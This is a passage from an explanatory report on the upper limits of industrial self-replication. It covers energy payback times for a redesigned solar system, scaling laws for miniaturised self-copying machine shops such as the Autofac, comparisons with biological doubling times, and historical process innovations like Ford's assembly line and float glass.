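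Both accounts can be true if each machine got better at its job but firms gave machines so many more jobs that capital per unit of output rose anyway. In that case, the best design for fast growth might leave as many tasks to workers as a 1947 factory did and use modern machines for the rest. Binder's program can't combine old and new methods this way, because it has to take an industry's methods from a single year. His figures for older methods could be too low for this reason, while the weak price comparisons might make them too high.

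Economic theory gives another reason to separate copying from improvement. Trammell and Korinek conclude in their literature review that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would make this happen sooner, but might not be enough to cause it without automated production.

### Why actual growth would be slower than the maximum

Every rate in the table is for an economy that reinvests everything it makes. If it reinvested only half, the doubling time with 2017 methods would be 20 months, and Binder's four to eight months would become roughly eight to sixteen. One reader asked why anyone would build so many factories if people did not want the goods. Others suggested arms races or grand ideological projects, but the reader thought these were special cases and not a normal continuation of economic growth. Binder's answer is competition. If two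 countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production after two years. Governments might therefore feel pressed to invest, though this doesn't show that they would.

Binder also didn't recalculate the effect of scarcer resources for the faster-growing economies. Scarcity cut the growth rate with 2017 methods by about a tenth, but older methods use a different mix of materials, so the effect could be larger or smaller. Oil is the most serious shortage. Building the capital for an economy four times today's size, or two doublings, would largely exhaust the reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries would cut the growth rate with 2017 methods from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, before accounting for any delays. That calculation includes only four hours of storage. One reader called this far too little for a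 reliable supply and Binder agreed, so the true rate with present-day solar equipment would be lower.

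## The energy limit on faster production

Switching to solar power slows Binder's model economy because today's solar equipment takes a long time to return the energy that went into making it. In the fourth instalment of his series, also from 2026, Binder drops his earlier restriction to methods that somebody has already used and asks how short that time could become if engineers designed the whole power system for fast copying.

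### Why payback time limits growth

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make, starting from raw materials, and delivers 10 MJ a day. Its energy payback time is ten days. If its owners put all this energy into making more panels, and nothing else limited production, the stock would grow by a tenth a day and double in about seven days (0.69 × 10). In general, if T is the energy payback time, the growth rate can't exceed 1/T. The limit applies to any economy that expands by building its own machines, because every industrial process uses energy. Greater efficiency raises the limit, but only until the processes approach their minimum possible energy use.

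Binder calculated payback times for a version of today's economy that runs entirely on electricity from large solar farms. Power generation has a payback time of 1.6 years, while machine tool making, the next slowest sector he lists, has one of about a month. Power generation alone therefore limits growth to 0.64 a year. The whole economy would grow at 0.48 a year, doubling in about 17 months. With the present mix of fuels, it would grow at 1.15 a year and double in just over seven months. These rates don't include construction lags.

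Studies that add up the energy used to make each component of a solar farm also find payback times of about a year for today's silicon panels. Many count a panel's output as the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which shortens the calculated payback time. For an economy that runs on the panels, only the electricity they deliver counts.

### The minimum energy in a kilogram

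Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least a fixed amount of energy, however efficient the furnace. Chemists calculate this minimum from the Gibbs free energy, a measure of the least work a chemical change requires. For most materials, the minimum is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

The world's best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. A kilogram of steel in Binder's design takes 13 MJ to make, compared with a minimum of 6.6 MJ, and a kilogram of polyethylene takes 28 MJ, compared with 17.5 MJ. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires more complex plants, for example with extra stages to recover heat, and those plants also take energy to build. Some materials take far more energy than their minimum, and the causes are hard to remove. Copper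 producers have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and titanium makers still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

If better chemistry can cut energy use by only a factor of two to four, most of the gain has to come from using less material. There is much more room for that, because the thickness of a layer can vary by a factor of thousands, while the energy needed to make a kilogram varies by about a factor of ten across most solid materials.

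### A solar panel made of plastic film

Binder's panel resembles the plastic sheeting farmers spread over fields. Robots would unroll it on the ground and pin it with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the staples, and has to last one year instead of a rooftop panel's twenty-five, since a fast-growing economy gains little from long-lived equipment.

The panel has two light-absorbing layers, one for visible light and one for near-infrared, an arrangement called a tandem cell. Both are made of perovskites, crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. Together the two layers weigh under five grams per square metre. Most of the remaining weight is plastic, which holds the panel together and protects it from weather. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture.

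Making a square metre of solar panel takes 4.08 MJ. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes that the panel converts 25% of this and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts, or 3.46 MJ a day. The panel generates the energy used to make it in about 1.2 days (4.08 ÷ 3.46).

It takes longer to generate the energy used to build the rest of the power system than the energy used to make the panel. The table gives Binder's figures for a system that stores power for the night and sends it 1,000 km, with the energy per watt also converted into the days needed to generate it.

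| Part of the system | Energy to make it (MJ per watt delivered) | Days to pay back |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The panels take longer here than they would alone because the system needs about 50% more of them to cover losses in the batteries and the line. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put in, while lithium-ion batteries return 85–90%. But lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage, and iron ore takes almost no energy to obtain.

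The distance between the panels and the factories affects the payback time more than any other design choice. It would be 4.3 days if the factories stood next to the panels and 28 days if they were 3,000 km away. Over long distances the batteries save energy overall, because a line that carries only daytime power needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium as one that carries a steady current. Even if every material were made with the theoretical minimum of energy, the 1,000 km system would have a payback time of 3.4 days.

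### The factories and the waiting

A payback of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in about a week, but that figure excludes the energy used to build the smelters, trucks and factories that make the system. That energy hardly matters when a smelter runs for thirty years. But in an economy growing at rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so the energy used to build it has been spread over little output.

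Binder measures this with a breakeven time, which is how long a machine must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build and turns out metal containing 62 million MJ a year, so it breaks even after 16 days. A factory for the silicon switches in the converters needs 151 days. To add up all 36 processes, Binder multiplies the days of payback that each one contributes by its breakeven time. The sum is 154, and the growth rate per day then has to satisfy

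1/g = 10.4 + 154 · g

The second term is the payback time the factories add, which rises with g because faster growth means younger machines. Solving for g gives 0.054 a day. At that rate, the factories add about eight days to the payback time, and the system doubles in 13 days.

Delays lengthen this further. A new solar field can't produce anything until sunrise, steel has to cool, and refining copper takes about a week. A new smelter has to warm up slowly so that its lining doesn't crack. The table shows the effect of each addition for the 1,000 km system with batteries.

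| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy in the power system only | 7 days |
| The same, with processing delays | 9 days |
| Energy in the factories too, without delays | 13 days |
| Factories, processing delays and factory building time | 16 days |
| Today's factories, without delays | 32 days |

Moving and storing materials adds further time. Binder tried delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, for systems with and without batteries and over distances of 0 and 1,000 km. The shortest doubling times stayed between about ten days and a month.

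Claude helped to design the power system, sized the factories and estimated how long they would take to build. It estimated two to three weeks for most of them and up to five for the hottest, much faster than the three to six months that Binder elsewhere considers plausible for robot crews. Yet slower construction changes the energy limit less than one might expect. If every factory took three months to build, the same method would give a doubling time of about 23 days, and at six months it would give about 33. The 32-day estimate for today's factories is also reassuring, because it uses the equipment that American industry owned in 2017 instead of Claude's factory designs, though it still relies on the thin panel and the new batteries.

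### Whether the panel would last a year

Nobody makes this kind of panel at scale, but researchers have built small ones. Perovskite-Info's *New in situ coating strategy* describes a flexible module with two perovskite layers and a certified efficiency of 23.0%, close to Binder's 25%. Its area was 20 square centimetres, less than half that of a credit card.

Single-layer perovskite film is closer to the market. The Japanese company Sekisui Chemical has launched one for selected public projects, according to Perovskite-Info's *SEKISUI CHEMICAL and SSF launch "SOLAFIL" film-type perovskite solar cells*. NEDO, the Japanese agency that funds the work, says the film is 30 cm wide and that the company is working towards one metre. The factory described in PV Tech's *Japan’s Sekisui Chemical to build 100MW perovskite solar cell factory* would have a capacity equal to about 0.4 square kilometres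 of Binder's panel, while meeting the world's present energy use would take about 450,000 square kilometres.

Outdoor tests of perovskites give mixed results. In the best one, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese manufacturer Microquanta followed 20 of the company's own modules for three years and measured an efficiency loss of only 2.83% (*Report on the relevance of perovskite module outdoor ageing performance*). Modules did worse in an independent one-year test in Italy, *Outdoor Measurements of Perovskite Modules* (2026). One fell from about 15% efficiency to about 12%, and another from the same production batch fell below 7%, according to TaiyangNews' *Outdoor Performance Of Perovskite Modules*.

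All of these modules had glass on both sides. Zhang and colleagues used two sheets 3.2 mm thick, which weigh about 16 kg per square metre in total, or 160 times as much as Binder's whole panel. If making glass takes about 10 MJ per kilogram, close to Binder's figure for porcelain, a panel producing 40 watts per square metre would need more than six weeks to generate the energy used to make its glass alone. The three-year result is therefore little evidence that a panel can be both durable and light enough for Binder's design.

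Plastic film is harder to seal because plastic and the layers on it expand by different amounts when they warm up, which can open cracks and let in moisture (Wąsiak-Maciejak, Ścigaj and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient inverted FA-Cs perovskite solar modules fabricated by blade-coating on PET foil*). Their modules on plastic foil reached up to 17.0% efficiency and kept 80% of their initial performance after 1,026 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity. Cells with two perovskite layers have a shorter record. In *Stabilising interconnecting layers for all-perovskite tandem photovoltaics*, Wang, Li and colleagues kept such cells above 90% of initial efficiency for 770 hours under simulated sunlight at 45 °C, but for only 220 hours at 85 °C. For comparison, a year at Binder's sunny site brings as much light as about 1,750 hours of full sun.

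Hours of laboratory testing are also hard to convert into months outdoors. Zhang and colleagues say that a dose of ultraviolet light reproduced about two years of outdoor ageing in their modules. Scientists quoted in pv magazine's *Outdoor testing identifies factors contributing to perovskite solar cell degradation* (2025) see no conclusive evidence that failing the standard accelerated tests predicts how long a device lasts outdoors.

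However, a one-year life would slow growth very little. If the stock doubles every 16 days, only about 2% of the panels ever made are more than three months old, so even film that failed after three months would have little effect. In a slower economy more panels would need replacing, but each would still have generated dozens of times the energy used to make its materials. The design would not work if the film failed within a few weeks.

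Binder considers a battery catalyst the biggest open assumption in the storage system. The catalyst, made of iron, nitrogen and carbon, helps the battery's iron react with air, and researchers have run it only for hundreds of hours. Simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency from 55% to about 50%, which would add little to the payback time.

### Running out of caesium, iodine and tin

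The world now uses about 18 terawatts (TW), or trillion watts, of power. Meeting that demand with Binder's system would use less of every element than known reserves contain. At 100 TW, the panels would need 0.31 million tonnes of caesium, compared with reserves of at most 0.19 million, and 9.1 million tonnes of iodine, compared with 6.3 million. Tin would run short near 1,000 TW, and copper only when panels covered most of the world's land.

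Chemical companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder expects engineers could design perovskites without caesium. But at one doubling every 16 days, the system would grow from 18 to 100 TW in about six weeks, so both alternatives would have to be ready before the expansion started.

### Fast energy in a slow economy

The economy can't double in two weeks just because its power system can. With today's fuel mix, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time of the sectors Binder lists, about 40 days. That would allow a growth rate of 9 a year, but the economy's actual maximum is 1.15. The rates differ because each sector's payback time counts only its own product. A steel mill can make the steel for another mill in 18 days, but the new mill also needs motors, cranes and buildings.

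To test what better energy technology could achieve, Binder made all energy free in his model of the present economy. The maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from just over seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limited growth. The redesigned power system would help a solar-powered economy much more, because its doubling time starts at 17 months.

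To get from months to weeks, engineers would have to redesign the other sectors as thoroughly as Binder redesigned solar power. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing. It is also harder to calculate from physical principles how fast these could be made. A robot's gearbox, for example, has to be precise as well as light, and the energy in its steel is a poor predictor of how long the gearbox takes to machine.

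## Smaller machines and faster copying

A small lathe finishes each step of machining a gearbox sooner than a large one because it has less distance to cover. Engineers could therefore speed up machining without any new science by building the same machines at a smaller scale.

### Why a small machine copies itself sooner

An exact model of a one-tonne lathe at one-fifth the size weighs 8 kg, or 125 times less, because its length, width and height are all five times smaller. If its parts move at the same speed in metres per second, each movement covers a fifth of the distance and takes a fifth of the time, so the small lathe finishes five parts while the large one finishes one. Those parts are 125 times lighter, so the small lathe produces a twenty-fifth of the weight per hour. But 125 small lathes weigh as much as the large one, and together they produce five times the weight of parts per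 hour.

Making a machine N times smaller in each dimension generally raises its output per kilogram N times, so a machine that builds copies of itself does so N times faster. Its mass falls by a factor of N³, which means copying time grows with the cube root of mass. A machine a thousand times heavier therefore takes ten times as long to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004) derive the same rule in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* for a chain of assembly machines in which each stage feeds a stage twice its size.

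The assumption of equal speed comes from the strength of materials. In a machine of length L, the force a part can carry without breaking grows with its cross-section, L², and its mass grows with L³, so the greatest safe acceleration is proportional to 1/L. A part accelerating over a distance L reaches a speed of √(2 × acceleration × L), so its greatest safe speed doesn't depend on L. *Nanosystems* (Drexler 1992), a book on machines built atom by atom, bases its scaling laws on this assumption of constant stress. *What can we learn from scaling?* (Schönenberger 2002) derives the same rule from springs, whose vibration frequency is inversely proportional to their size. Cutting tools are limited instead by heat at the cutting edge, but machinists also express that limit as a speed, in metres per minute.

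Two teaching pages from Union College, *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems* and *Scaling of Electromagnetic Systems*, summarise Drexler's laws. The table applies the main ones to a machine at one-fifth size and adds the standard rule for cooling.

| Quantity | Proportional to | At one-fifth size |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one movement | L | 5 times shorter |
| Output per kilogram of machine | 1/L | 5 times greater |
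| Mechanical power per kilogram | 1/L | 5 times greater |
| Time until parts wear out | L | 5 times shorter |
| Force the parts can carry | L² | 25 times smaller |
| Magnetic force between two currents | L⁴ | 625 times smaller |
| Time for a hot part to cool right through | L² | 25 times shorter |

The small machine wears out in a fifth of the time but works five times faster, so it makes as many copies in its lifetime as the large one.

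Other effects can cancel the gain:

- Ovens and furnaces. Small castings cool very quickly, but a small furnace has more wall for each kilogram of metal inside and wastes more heat.
- Electric motors. Cutting force falls 25-fold at one-fifth size, but the force between two coils falls 625-fold. Permanent magnets keep their field when they shrink, which limits the fall to 125-fold, still five times too much. A small machine therefore needs proportionally larger motors. Motors driven by electric charge do better, since Schönenberger's rule for the force on a charged plate is L².
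- Oil. In a thick fluid, Schönenberger finds that speed has to fall in proportion to size, so a small part takes as long to cross its short distance as a large part takes to cross a long one.
- Sticking. Weight falls faster than the attraction between surfaces, so very small parts cling to the gripper that should release them.
- Tolerances. A 50 mm shaft may run well with a gap of 0.05 mm, but a 10 mm shaft needs 0.01 mm. If the tools can't hold the finer tolerance, the small machine is looser than the original.
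- Chemistry. Glue that takes an hour to cure on a large part takes about an hour on a small one.

### The Autofac

In 2024 the engineer Carl Feynman proposed a self-copying machine shop called the Autofac. It would be a metal shed one metre on each side, weighing 50 kg and full of robot arms and machine tools at about a fifth of normal size. An AI in a distant data centre would run it. Given 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts, it would build a copy of itself in about a month, leaving a can of scrap.

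Feynman estimated the copying time from the price of machine tools. He subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages, which gave about a year for one machinist to build a complete machine shop. A machinist he consulted agreed, though Feynman called this weak evidence. He then divided by four because robots work around the clock and doubled the result because they are clumsier than people. That gives about half a year for a full-sized shop, which would weigh 6,250 kg and fill 125 cubic metres. Dividing by five to account for the smaller size gives about five weeks.

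| Time since the start | Autofacs (50 kg, 5 weeks) | Full-sized shops (6,250 kg, 25 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, weighing 50 kg | 1, weighing 6.25 tonnes |
| One year | about 1,000, weighing 50 tonnes | 4, weighing 25 tonnes |
| Two years | about 1 million, weighing 50,000 tonnes | 16, weighing 100 tonnes |

The Autofacs start 125 times lighter and need about ten months to catch up in weight, but after that the gap widens quickly.

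Counting transport, marketing and profit as wages makes the estimated copying time too long. Feynman acknowledged that he might also have overlooked specialised machines that save toolmakers a lot of labour, which would make the estimate too short. The small shop's five-week copying time also depends on every step getting faster as the machines shrink. If a tenth of the original 25 weeks went on steps that take equally long at any size, the small shop would need seven weeks.

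The design also uses a lot of energy. Running continuously for five weeks at Feynman's figure of 3 kW takes about 180 megajoules per kilogram of machine, 14 times what Binder's solar design allows for making a kilogram of steel. The energy payback of an Autofac would therefore depend much more on the machining than on making the metal.

Feynman's rule implies that an even smaller cube would copy itself faster. He stopped at a factor of five because going further would push some processes past reasonable limits, and he wanted to avoid techniques that only watchmakers use. Binder's estimate of four to eight months for the best existing methods doesn't include any gain from miniaturisation. Commenting on it in 2026, Feynman wrote that his own calculation had also started from a doubling time of about a year, and that the largest single improvement came from making everything smaller.

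### Objections to the Autofac

By weight, 92% of what an Autofac needs is steel and 6% is lubricant and cutting fluid. The remaining 2%, about a kilogram, includes wire, grinding wheels, insulation and all the electronics, and Feynman would buy it from outside. One commenter thought Feynman had badly underestimated the effort needed to produce this kilogram. Feynman replied that he had taken the proportions from the US economy as a whole, and granted that these parts are worth far more per kilogram than steel. His plan calls for a billion Autofacs after three years, which would require a million tonnes of such parts. If the industries that make them double only once a year, the Autofacs can't keep doubling every five weeks for long. The machines copy nearly all of their own weight, but that is a poor guide to how self-sufficient they are, because the parts they can't make include the computer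 chips.

Steelmaking is also hard to shrink. Feynman guessed that a batch of molten steel should be at least a cubic metre, because smaller batches lose heat too quickly. A mill pouring five such batches a day could supply about 15,000 Autofacs. This need not slow the doubling much, since one mill serves so many machines, but the mill is large and still has to be built.

Cutting tools wear out, and another commenter called them a major cost. Feynman planned to use steel bits, which an Autofac could soften, sharpen and harden again by itself, though the commenter noted that the steel for such bits contains uncommon metals. Modern shops prefer carbide because it stays hard at higher temperatures and cuts faster, so the copying time Feynman derived from present-day prices assumes faster tools than his machine would have.

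The commenter's broader objection was that specialists had already chosen plastics, carbide and human maintenance because they cost less, so a machine that avoids them must be less efficient. Feynman accepted some inefficiency because the machine only has to make things worth more than its inputs. Beyond that, he wanted the shortest copying time. Binder found that 1947 factories could copy themselves faster than modern ones if labour were free, which suggests that specialists' choices are a poor guide to what copies fastest.

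Small errors could also build up over the generations. One reader asked whether an Autofac could make a drill bit as precise as its own. Feynman answered that toolmakers worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make more precise tools from less precise ones, and that each generation would need only a little of this correction. That is a good answer in principle, but he did not estimate how much time the correction would add to each copy.

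Running unattended for five weeks would be hard too. A commenter described a former employer that had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Runs of six hours or more without human help were common, but some machining cells still needed frequent attention. The industrial explosion scenario assumes AI good enough to solve this, but Feynman's argument that the machine was already feasible in 2024 depended on that year's AI.

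Finally, people want full-sized goods. Feynman's answer, repeated in 2026, is to let the small machines multiply first and then build larger ones. After a year, 1,000 Autofacs would make 10 tonnes of machinery a week, equal in weight to 1.6 full-sized shops. The four full-sized shops would together make one new shop about every six weeks, a tenth as much machinery per week.

But a tiny lathe can't turn a large shaft. Freitas and Merkle conjecture that a self-copying machine works most efficiently on parts about the same size as its own, so the Autofacs would need to pass work on to machines of intermediate sizes. In the chain of assembly machines they describe, adding a stage twice the size of the last doubles the time the whole chain needs to produce its own weight. An industry that makes full-sized goods would therefore gain speed only from the share of its machines that stays small. Feynman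 said he didn't know how best to divide the stock between small and large machines and left the question to economists.

### What engineers have built

The physicist Richard Feynman proposed a shrinking machine shop in 1959. An operator would use remote-controlled hands to build a quarter-sized copy of the shop, then use that copy to build one a quarter of its size, and so on. Each stage would make ten sets of hands, so the number of tools would grow as they shrank. A billion lathes at 1/4000 scale would use less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe. He expected precision to get worse at every step unless the operator corrected it, for instance by grinding each new lead screw (the long screw that positions a lathe's tool) until it was as accurate for its size as the original. Foresight Institute's *Feynman’s Path to Nanotech (part 3)* asks why nobody has tried this.

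Several people have built single small machines. Richard Feynman offered $1,000 for an electric motor no larger than a cube 1/64 of an inch across, and the engineer William McLellan won it within a year. According to Freitas and Merkle, his motor had 13 parts and ran at 2,000 revolutions per minute, an ordinary speed for a hand-sized motor. At the same surface speed, a motor a hundred times smaller than that should turn a hundred times faster.

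In 1994 the Japanese company Nippondenso built a working electric car 4.8 mm long, a 1/1000 copy of Toyota's first model. Its top speed was 10 centimetres per second, a hundredth of the speed of a real car doing 36 km/h. It showed visible wear after about half an hour of running, and a tiny drop of lubricant made the mechanism seize. Workers assembled its 24 parts by hand with a micromanipulator, and each car cost more than a full-sized luxury car. The car was a showpiece that wasn't designed for speed, but its motor, friction and assembly were all worse than the simple rule would suggest.

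Five years later, three Japanese companies in the government's Micro Machine Project unveiled a robot 5 mm long that could lift almost twice its own weight and moved about 2 mm per second. By 2004 researchers in Japan, Europe and the United States were also working on tabletop factories. Carnegie Mellon University's "minifactories" combined small conveyors and robot arms to assemble electromechanical equipment. A Berkeley group planned a desktop system that would fold, bond and assemble parts a tenth of a millimetre across into tiny robots, but said it did not intend the system to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle list more than a dozen such efforts but give no production rates, so their list shows that people can build small machinery but not that it makes more per kilogram than larger machinery.

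There may be ordinary reasons why nobody has built a small self-copying factory. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a millionfold expansion takes about 20 doublings, or 2 to 20 years if each doubling takes between about a month and a year. Investors would have to pay skilled operators throughout and might end up with an obsolete factory. Cheap AI operators would remove much of that cost, and 20 doublings of five weeks take just under two years. Foresight Institute points out that such a factory is also hard to design. Engineers normally start by specifying what a factory will make, but here the product is the factory itself, so they can't complete the specification until they finish the design, and every change to the design also changes the specification.

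### What living things suggest about the limit

To see how strongly copying time depends on size, Freitas and Merkle plotted it against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, a few of them built and most only proposed. The trend line is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ · M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms, so something weighing 1 kg takes about seven months. The time grows with the fourth root of mass, more slowly than the cube root that the simple rule gives for machines. A common explanation is that animals distribute food and oxygen through branching networks. The table compares several machine proposals with the line, adding Carl Feynman's two designs, which appeared later.

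| Proposal | Mass | Claimed copying time | Time on the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lackner and Wendt's self-copying machines | 20 kg | 4½ months | 14 months |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 5 weeks | 18 months |
| Feynman's full-sized machine shop | 6,250 kg | 25 weeks | 5 years |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's self-copying space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |

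The three proposals that Freitas and Merkle cite miss the line by factors of three to ten. Freitas and Merkle call this close, which it is on a chart covering 20 orders of magnitude in mass. Nobody has built any of the machines in the table, so the claimed times are designers' estimates. The species data also use different measures for different species. For mammals and birds, Freitas and Merkle used the length of gestation or incubation, which leaves out the time a young animal needs to mature. For trees they used the time to first flowering, and for bacteria the time between cell divisions.

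Starting materials explain some of the spread. The NASA factory would have to process lunar soil, while the Autofac receives castings and finished electronics. Freitas and Merkle mention a Lego robot that copies itself unusually fast for its weight, and they attribute this partly to its simplicity.

Davidson and Hadshar consider doubling in days or weeks a reasonable upper bound on the speed of robots, based on fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, which need about six weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar chose animals with brains because a self-copying industry needs machines that can do complicated work. One reader objected that this should be a lower bound, because nothing pushed evolution toward the fastest possible design, and nobody would treat the speed of a cheetah as the limit for a vehicle. Freitas and Merkle similarly treat organisms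 as benchmarks for the minimum performance to expect from future machines. But by their own measure, the molecular assembler they designed is at least a thousand times slower than living things of its size.

The reader is right that biology sets no ceiling. Fruit flies prove that something with a brain can double in days, and a superhuman designer might do better. But they don't prove that a machine shop can, because an organism differs from a factory in several ways that make copying easier:

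- Food. Flies and rats eat sugars, fats and proteins that other organisms have already made. If the wheat field counted as part of the rat, the doubling time would include a growing season. Duckweed, a floating plant, is a better comparison, since it builds itself from light, air and dissolved minerals and can double in about two days.
- Parallel work. An animal grows everywhere at once, because each of its cells contains its own molecular machinery. A lathe cuts one part at a time, and the robot that assembles the parts has to reach each one from outside.
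- Range of products. A fly makes only flies. An industrial base has to make steel, bearings, chips and cranes.

Freitas and Merkle expect that machines a metre or more across will take months or years to copy themselves without molecular-scale manufacturing. Days or weeks looks optimistic for such machines, and even the Autofac's five-week copying time depends on outside suppliers for the electronics.

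Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machines that copy themselves quickly could at some point switch to building more complicated ones, either by instinct or on instructions from an AI. One reader proposed doing this with living tissue. Engineered creatures would multiply as fast as fruit flies, merge, and change into large working animals, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. The animals would then build ordinary mines and factories. This might supply workers very quickly, but the materials and machinery needed for the mines and factories would still limit how fast they could be built.

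## Past inventions that multiplied factory output

Engineers have multiplied factory output several times without shrinking the machines. These cases are the best evidence that a redesign can greatly raise output in practice, and they show how long the gains took. But most of the inventors wanted to save labour, while how fast factories can copy themselves depends mainly on saving capital and time.

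Brian Potter, who writes about construction and manufacturing, studied such gains in *The Origins of Efficiency* (2025). According to American Affairs' *The Long March of Process*, a review of the book, he describes production as a series of steps that turn materials into a product. In the ideal process, materials flow through continuously, with no waiting and no unnecessary steps. Engineers have moved towards this ideal in several ways:

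- doing many steps at the same time
- running the same equipment faster
- handling larger amounts at once
- removing steps
- replacing separate batches with a continuous flow
- merging many parts into one
- redesigning the product to suit the process.

### Ford's moving assembly line

Before 1913, workers at Ford's Highland Park plant in Michigan built each car where it stood. On a moving line, each worker does one small job while others work on the cars ahead and behind. Ford's engineers first tried this with the flywheel magneto, which makes electricity for the ignition and took one person about 20 minutes to assemble. *The Moving Assembly Line Debuted at the Highland Park Plant* describes how the engineers split the job among 29 people, which cut the labour to 13 minutes per magneto. They then raised the line to a better height, moved it with a chain and reduced the crew to 14. According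 to Assembly Magazine, this cut the labour to five minutes per magneto and let the crew make 1,335 a day.

In October 1913 Ford tried the same moving-line approach on the chassis, using a winch to drag it past 140 workers along a 150-foot line (Ford, 2013). The first trial more than halved the 12½ hours of labour per chassis. Within a year, a longer line and a chain drive had cut the labour to 93 minutes, an eightfold improvement (HISTORY.com, *Moving assembly line debuts at Ford factory*, 2010).

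Each chassis on Ford's assembly line took 93 minutes of labour, which The Henry Ford's museum page *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* misdescribes as a finished car every 93 minutes. By April 1914, three parallel lines were turning out more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours (The Henry Ford's *Ford Model T Assembly Line, Highland Park Plant, 1914*), or one every 24 seconds. At 93 minutes each, that takes about 230 workers, compared with nearly 1,900 under the old method.

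The assembly line probably raised output per unit of capital too, since it consisted of little more than a winch and a chain, and each chassis took up floor space for less time. Saving labour would matter little in an economy with cheap robots.

Joining steps together also means that a stoppage at one station can halt the whole line. If 29 stations each stop 1% of the time, independently of one another, and no parts are stored between them, the line runs only about 75% of the time (0.99²⁹).

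### More work from each lathe and furnace

High-speed steel raised output per machine more directly. A steel cutting tool softens when it gets hot, which limits how fast a lathe can cut. Between 1898 and 1900, Frederick Taylor and Maunsel White at Bethlehem Steel found that chromium-tungsten steel tools stayed hard at much higher speeds if they were heated almost to their melting point during manufacture. Taylor reported that these tools did two to four times as much work as others.

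The whole shop gained less than that, because a lathe stands idle while workers load and unload it. In 1895 a speaker at an engineering meeting said that loading often took longer than cutting, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983). If a lathe cuts for half its working time, cutting three times as fast raises its output by only 50%. Many existing machines also ran too slowly for the new tools, and Taylor complained that machinists had to fit new pulleys before they could use the proper speeds.

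The Bessemer process raised output by making batches bigger. Iron from a blast furnace contains too much carbon to be tough. Before Bessemer, workers removed the carbon in small furnaces that each produced at most about 0.7 tonnes a day, and nobody could make these furnaces bigger (Kiel University's *Making Steel after 1870*). Henry Bessemer blew air through molten iron in a large vessel called a converter. The air burned off the carbon, and the burning kept the metal hot without any fuel. A converter could treat five tonnes in about twenty minutes.

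Early Bessemer converters stood idle for most of the day. In 1868 the best American mill made about 500 tons a month with two five-ton converters, which is fewer than two batches per converter per day. The engineer Holley reported in *Recent Improvements in Bessemer Machinery* (1874) that the same equipment was producing more every year, chiefly because managers and workers had learned to organise the work better. The gain in output per unit of capital therefore came partly from the invention and partly from years of learning to keep the converters running.

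Michael Owens's bottle machine mostly saved labour. It sucked molten glass into a mould with a pump and then blew it into shape with air. The University of Toledo gives nearly 13,000 bottles a day for the 1905 model, compared with about 3,500 made by hand. Machine Design's *Bottle maker* gives 17,280 in 24 hours for an earlier version, compared with 2,880 by hand in a 12-hour shift, or 5,760 with a second shift. By either account, one machine made three to four times as many bottles a day as crews working by hand.

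The cost of making bottles fell much further, from $1.80 to 12 cents per gross (144 bottles), because two operators replaced six men and several boys. The crew had used cheap blowpipes and moulds, whereas the machine was very complicated, so output per unit of capital may have risen only slightly, or even fallen. If robots were cheap, an economy trying to double quickly might do better with robots using blowpipes than with the machine.

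### Removing steps and merging parts

Before float glass, makers of flat glass for shop windows and mirrors had to grind and polish it. In 1935 the British company Pilkington introduced a machine that ground both sides at once, but grinding removed 20% of the glass (Time's *Pilkington Shines Again*). In the float process, a continuous ribbon of glass leaves the furnace and spreads out on a bath of molten tin. Gravity and surface tension make it flat, so it needs no grinding. Without the 20% loss, a furnace yields 25% more finished glass. The factory also saves capital and labour because it no longer needs grinding machines or the space they occupied.

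Some recent cars use very large aluminium castings, which also remove steps from production, but the effect on capital is less favourable. A press with several thousand tonnes of force squeezes molten aluminium into a mould and makes a large section of the car's underbody in one piece. In the rear floor of Tesla's Model Y, one casting replaced 171 sheet-metal parts, 1,600 welds and 300 robots, according to *A Technological Assessment*, a review of the method by Strano, Caroli and colleagues (2026). Engineers had to redesign the product for this. Heat treatment normally strengthens aluminium castings, but it would warp one this large, so metallurgists developed alloys that are strong enough without it.

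A casting takes less than 100 seconds, while the 33 or so operations it replaces add up to nearly 30 minutes. This comparison says little about output, because a conventional plant does many of those operations at the same time. The review also gives costs for two lines that each make 100,000 rear floors a year:

| | Steel stamping and joining | Aluminium casting |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and tooling | $2.3–3.4 million | $7.2–7.5 million |
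| Parts started per hour | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| Share of parts good enough to use | 97% | 85% |
| Good parts per hour | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Labour cost per part | $28 | $11–23 |

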